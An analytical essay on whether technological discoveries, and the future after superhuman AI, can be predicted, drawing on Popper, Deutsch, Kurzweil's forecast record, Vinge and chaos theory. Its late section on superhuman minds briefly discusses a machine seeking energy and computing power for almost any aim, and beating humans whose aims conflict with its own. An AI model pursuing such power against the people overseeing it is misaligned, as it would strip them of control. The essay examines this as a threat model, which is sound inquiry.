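The line between combination and radical novelty isn't always clear. Someone who has watched a log roll downhill already has part of the idea of a wheel. The Stone Age forecaster could also have predicted that people would find a way for one person to move a heavy load over flat ground. That prediction describes a function and doesn't require any idea of a wheel. Mises Wire notes that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

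Some functions, however, can't be named before a discovery has been made. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted faster DNA sequencing, because nobody knew that DNA existed. noah's notes, a collection of personal notes on the subject, gives the stronger example that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power at all, so they didn't even think it unlikely. That was broadly true in 1900, but by 1914 H. G. Wells had written a novel about atomic energy and atomic bombs, drawing on recent work on radioactivity. Nobody built a reactor for almost another thirty years. People can therefore conceive of a function long before anyone knows how to achieve it.

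MacIntyre also gave an argument from mathematics, about a hypothetical program that predicts which unproved statements in some branch of mathematics will be proved within ten years. He argued that the program would need a general procedure for separating provable statements from the rest, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown in the 1930s that no such procedure exists for arithmetic. But Church's theorem doesn't make the future of mathematics impossible to predict, though it is certainly hard, because the theorem concerns proofs of any length. Mathematicians can write only so many pages in ten years, and a computer could in principle check every possible proof up to that length, although the search would take far too long to be practical. The program would also have to identify only some of the statements, which is easier still.

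Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that what people discover is less arbitrary than the wheel story implies. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) notes that Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. He also argues that if Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both died young, someone else would have arrived at evolution by natural selection. If so, existing knowledge sometimes leaves only a few possible next steps. Most forecasters still can't predict those steps, because the people best able to see them are usually the ones about to make the discovery.

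### Roadmaps and known targets

For about two decades, until 2016, the semiconductor industry published editions of a roadmap that listed, year by year, how small the parts of a chip would have to be and how precisely factories would have to make them. The editors coloured an entry red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture to that specification. For these entries, the roadmap forecast when a requirement would have to be met but could not identify the invention that would meet it.

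The industry often met the requirements with a different method from the one it expected. Around 2000, many engineers planned to print finer patterns by switching from 193-nanometre light to 157-nanometre light. Within a few years they gave this up and instead put a film of water between the lens and the chip, which shortened the wavelength of the 193-nanometre light to about 134 nanometres. Chips continued to get denser, so a forecast of density alone would have been correct even though many engineers had been wrong about the method.

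A roadmap is also a plan, so foresight only partly explains its success. Suppliers spent money to meet its dates and expected their customers to do the same. If the industry had stopped paying for the research, the forecasts would have failed.

Searches with a known target show the same difference between function and method. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in fifteen years, and declared success in 2003. It did much of the work with machines that came on the market only in the late 1990s. The organisers could set a date because people had already read short stretches of DNA and the rest was a matter of scale. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity. Bhabha named the function as clearly as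 the genome organisers did, but nobody knew what kind of work remained.

A strong theory can sometimes predict part of a discovery's content too. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to describe an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. A French chemist found the element, gallium, four years later and at first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave 5.9. Popper could fairly reply that the real discovery was the periodic table, which nobody had predicted, and that gallium only confirmed it. Even on that view, one discovery can make the content of later ones predictable.

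Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are strongest for new ideas that no existing theory implies. They also apply indirectly to technical capabilities that depend on such ideas. A forecaster can say that people will want a cure for dementia, but can't predict on good grounds when it will arrive if the cure requires a concept nobody has yet.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

*The Beginning of Infinity*, a Times Higher Education review of David Deutsch's 2011 book, explains how the physicist, a follower of Popper, separates prediction from prophecy. Prediction rests rationally on present knowledge, while prophecy comes from an inability to imagine future knowledge. Malthus's expectation that population would outgrow the food supply is a typical prophecy. He could not have known about artificial fertiliser, so he reasoned as though nothing like it would appear. Optimists make the same mistake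 when they assume that the discovery they need will arrive on schedule.

Deutsch goes further, denying in a passage quoted in noah's notes that a good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. The cost forecasts for solar panels seem to be a counterexample, since new knowledge affected the outcome and the forecasters gave probabilities that could be checked. Deutsch could answer that a falling cost curve is not an explanation, so its past success gives no reason to expect it to continue. That is a good warning against relying on a curve without a mechanism, but it doesn't show that such forecasts are worthless. If a method has given roughly correct error margins for dozens of technologies, it is reasonable to use it for another similar one even if nobody can fully explain why it works.

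His own view also allows forecasts about which inventions are possible. *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from the same book, argues that anything the laws of physics permit can be achieved with the right knowledge. On this principle, a physicist can know today that human-level thinking machines are possible, because brains are physical objects that already think at that level. But the principle gives no date, and a growth curve can't supply one unless someone knows which point on the curve corresponds to the missing knowledge.

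### A list from 1967 and one from 1999

Old forecasts make it possible to compare totals with functions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Nearly all the items are functions. The list includes pocket telephones and the widespread use of computers in business, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

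Richard Albright evaluated Kahn and Wiener's list of predicted innovations in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Fewer than half of the innovations had occurred by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The forecasts in every other field did much worse. Albright attributed the difference to decades of steady improvement in the cost and performance of computing, which let Kahn and Wiener foresee which uses would become affordable.

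This is some of the best evidence that a growth curve can help predict functions. A pocket telephone was easy to imagine in 1967, and the main obstacles were size and price, which the trend in chips was removing. No comparable trend was bringing hibernation closer. The evidence is limited, though, because a hundred items spread over several fields leave few in each, and judges had to decide what counted as an innovation occurring. The score also ignores everything that Kahn and Wiener left out. This kind of scoring therefore misses the failures Popper had in mind, in which nobody thought of the invention in advance.

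Kurzweil made a longer set of predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, divided those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reported that 42% of the ratings from his nine volunteers were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself had reviewed a list of 147 predictions in 2010 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. The gap exists partly because the volunteers interpreted some of his wording more strictly than he did.

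Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, also from the 1999 book, and 34 volunteers. The volunteers rated statements plainly false more than half the time. He had considered the earlier result quite good for ten-year forecasts, and the later one was much worse. Neither study had a comparison group, so the percentages don't show whether another informed person would have done better. Many of the statements also depend on one another. If people don't wear displays in their glasses, several predictions about what they see there fail together.

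By 2009, Kurzweil's computing curves had largely held, while his claims about how computers would be used had largely failed. He had predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second, and by then a graphics card costing a few hundred dollars had a higher peak speed. He had also predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer, but they were still typing.

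Kurzweil's forecast of computing power for 2019 was also wrong. He expected $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,100 in 2019, to buy 20,000 trillion calculations a second. That sum would have bought five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, but not the computer needed to run them. Together the cards could perform about 67 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or roughly 550 trillion of the less precise kind used in AI, so the forecast was too high by a factor of between about 35 and 300. If speed per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumed, the hardware was five to eight years behind his forecast. The difficulty of predicting how computers would be used therefore can't explain all the failures in his 2019 predictions.

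Many predictions about how technology would be used failed because of people's choices, not because knowledge was missing. Dictation software was on sale in 2009 and virtual-reality headsets in 2019, but most people didn't want to spend their day using them. MacIntyre treats decisions that people have not yet made as a separate source of unpredictability, which seems a better explanation here than Popper's. A curve of computing power can't be used to predict such decisions, including whether office workers will prefer typing to dictation.

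### Minds greater than ours

Popper's argument applies in every century, including those in which people are the most intelligent beings. Vinge's prediction horizon instead arises because minds greater than ours would be making the important decisions. The strong form of the claim, which Yudkowsky illustrated with Deep Blue, is that only an equally intelligent mind could predict those decisions.

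Even in chess, a weaker player can sometimes predict a stronger one's moves. If a champion has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Someone who is no good at chess can also predict an ordinary chess program's moves by running a copy of it. Superhuman machines would still have to obey the laws of physics, so if those laws are roughly as we think, no machine will send a signal faster than light.

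The more important reply is that one can predict that a stronger player will win without predicting the moves. Yudkowsky developed this argument in essays from 2008, using a thought experiment. Suppose a novice plays Garry Kasparov and, before each of Kasparov's turns, writes down a probability for every possible move. Kasparov is then replaced with a machine that picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The novice is equally uncertain about either opponent's next move, but should expect to lose to Kasparov and has a good chance of beating the machine. Knowing that Kasparov is strong therefore helps the novice predict the result in a way that the move probabilities alone do not.

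In an invented example, the novice guesses each of Kasparov's moves correctly a quarter of the time. The chance of guessing forty in a row is then less than one in 10²⁴, while the chance that Kasparov wins is well over 99%.

But the rules of chess specify what each player is trying to achieve. A forecaster who didn't know a superhuman machine's aims could predict only that it would probably get what it wanted. Energy and computing power are plausibly useful for almost any aim, which would lead a machine to seek them whatever else it wanted, but nobody has a superhuman machine to test this on. The chess reply therefore refutes the claim of absolute unpredictability, but it doesn't restore the detailed forecasts that Vinge thought we would lose.

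### One horizon or many

In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tyler objects to the idea of a single date at which prediction stops. He attributes the limits of foresight to chaos, in which small uncertainties about the present grow into large ones about the future. How far ahead prediction is possible ranges from seconds to billions of years, depending on what is being predicted.

The arithmetic is that of exponential growth. If an error starts at size δ and doubles every d days, it reaches a size Δ after

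d × log₂(Δ/δ)

days. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error of 1% then grows to 100% in about 13 days. Measuring today's weather ten times as accurately adds less than a week. For the orbits of the inner planets, the same kind of growth takes millions of years, so astronomers can be confident about where Mars will be in 2100 although nobody knows whether it will rain in London next month.

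Tyler also doubts that superhuman intelligence will arrive on a particular date. People differ in intelligence, and machines are far ahead of us at some things and far behind at others, so he expects them to overtake us gradually.

Both points are strong objections to a single horizon that covers everything, but many horizons could still move closer within a few years. Suppose a city's transport plan usually becomes obsolete after the technological change that comes with 35 years of 2% growth. If a surge packed that growth into one year, the plan would be obsolete in a year, while forecasts about Mars would be unaffected. Vinge's claim is more defensible as a prediction that foresight about human affairs will shorten sharply.

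A horizon can also arise without any superhuman minds. Hamacher, whose 2006 model Sandberg summarises, criticised the growth equations of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil for leaving out competition, coordination problems and resource allocation. He replaced them with a cobweb model, in which this season's quantity of a product sets its price, and that price determines how much producers supply next season. Depending on the supply and demand curves, the market may settle down, cycle or behave chaotically.

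A small example of such a market, with invented curves, shows how. Let the price be p = 1 − q, where q is the quantity on sale, and let producers respond by supplying

4 × p × (1 − p)

next season. They supply more as the price rises to 0.5 and less after that, as people might do who would rather work shorter hours once they earn enough. The table follows two markets that begin almost identically.

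| Season | Quantity, starting at 0.300 | Quantity, starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

A forecast based on a starting quantity measured with an error of 0.001 would be useful for about six seasons. The error doubles every season on average, so a measurement a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten more seasons. If the 4 in the formula were 2.8, the market would settle at a quantity of about 0.64 from almost any start, and forecasts would stay useful however far ahead they looked.

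Hamacher's horizon, unlike Vinge's, always stays a certain number of seasons ahead of the forecaster. However, the economy could change from stable to chaotic at a particular date, and Sandberg reports that horizons became more likely when Hamacher varied the model to imitate new products replacing old ones. The model doesn't show that real markets are near such a change.

A forecaster who can't predict the chaotic market's quantity for next year can still predict some of its long-run behavior. For almost any starting value, the quantity averages 0.5 over a long period and exceeds 0.75 in a third of seasons.

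### Whether "nothing can be predicted" can be tested

The claim that nothing can be predicted after the singularity is itself a prediction about what follows, and it is easy to refute if taken literally. Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse over the United States on 12 August 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity, and a superhuman machine could not prevent it without changing the Moon's position.

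A version of the claim limited to human affairs can pass the clairvoyance test if someone specifies the forecasts. For example, forecasters today could give probabilities for a thousand yes-or-no questions about wages, wars, laws and lifespans ten years after the first superhuman machine. If their Brier score were no better than that of someone who always said 50%, the claim would have survived a serious test. If they did about as well as forecasters had done over ten-year periods before the machine, the claim would be wrong. The test still needs an agreed rule for when a machine counts as superhuman, and Vinge's date is hard to check for the same reason. The test also can't be finished before the event, and Sandberg thinks historical growth data probably can't be used to support or dispute this kind of horizon.

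The claim is harder to reconcile with promises and warnings about life beyond the horizon, some of which Vinge made himself. In his 1993 essay, he named human extinction as one possible outcome and said superhuman minds would probably communicate with one another far faster than speech allows. He could consistently list extinction as a possibility without giving it a probability. But his remark about communication is a forecast, which he could make only if the horizon was not absolute.

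A warning about superhuman machines needs at least some foresight. Some people argue that ignorance is itself a reason for caution, as a driver slows down in fog, but the driver knows that roads have bends and that slow crashes do less harm than fast ones. If we knew nothing about a future with such machines, delay might be as dangerous as haste, and we would have no reason to prefer either. The chess reply provides a little foresight, because even without knowing how a far more capable machine would win, people can expect to lose to it if its aims conflict with theirs. Promising a good outcome requires knowing the machine's aims, which a curve of its growing abilities does not show.
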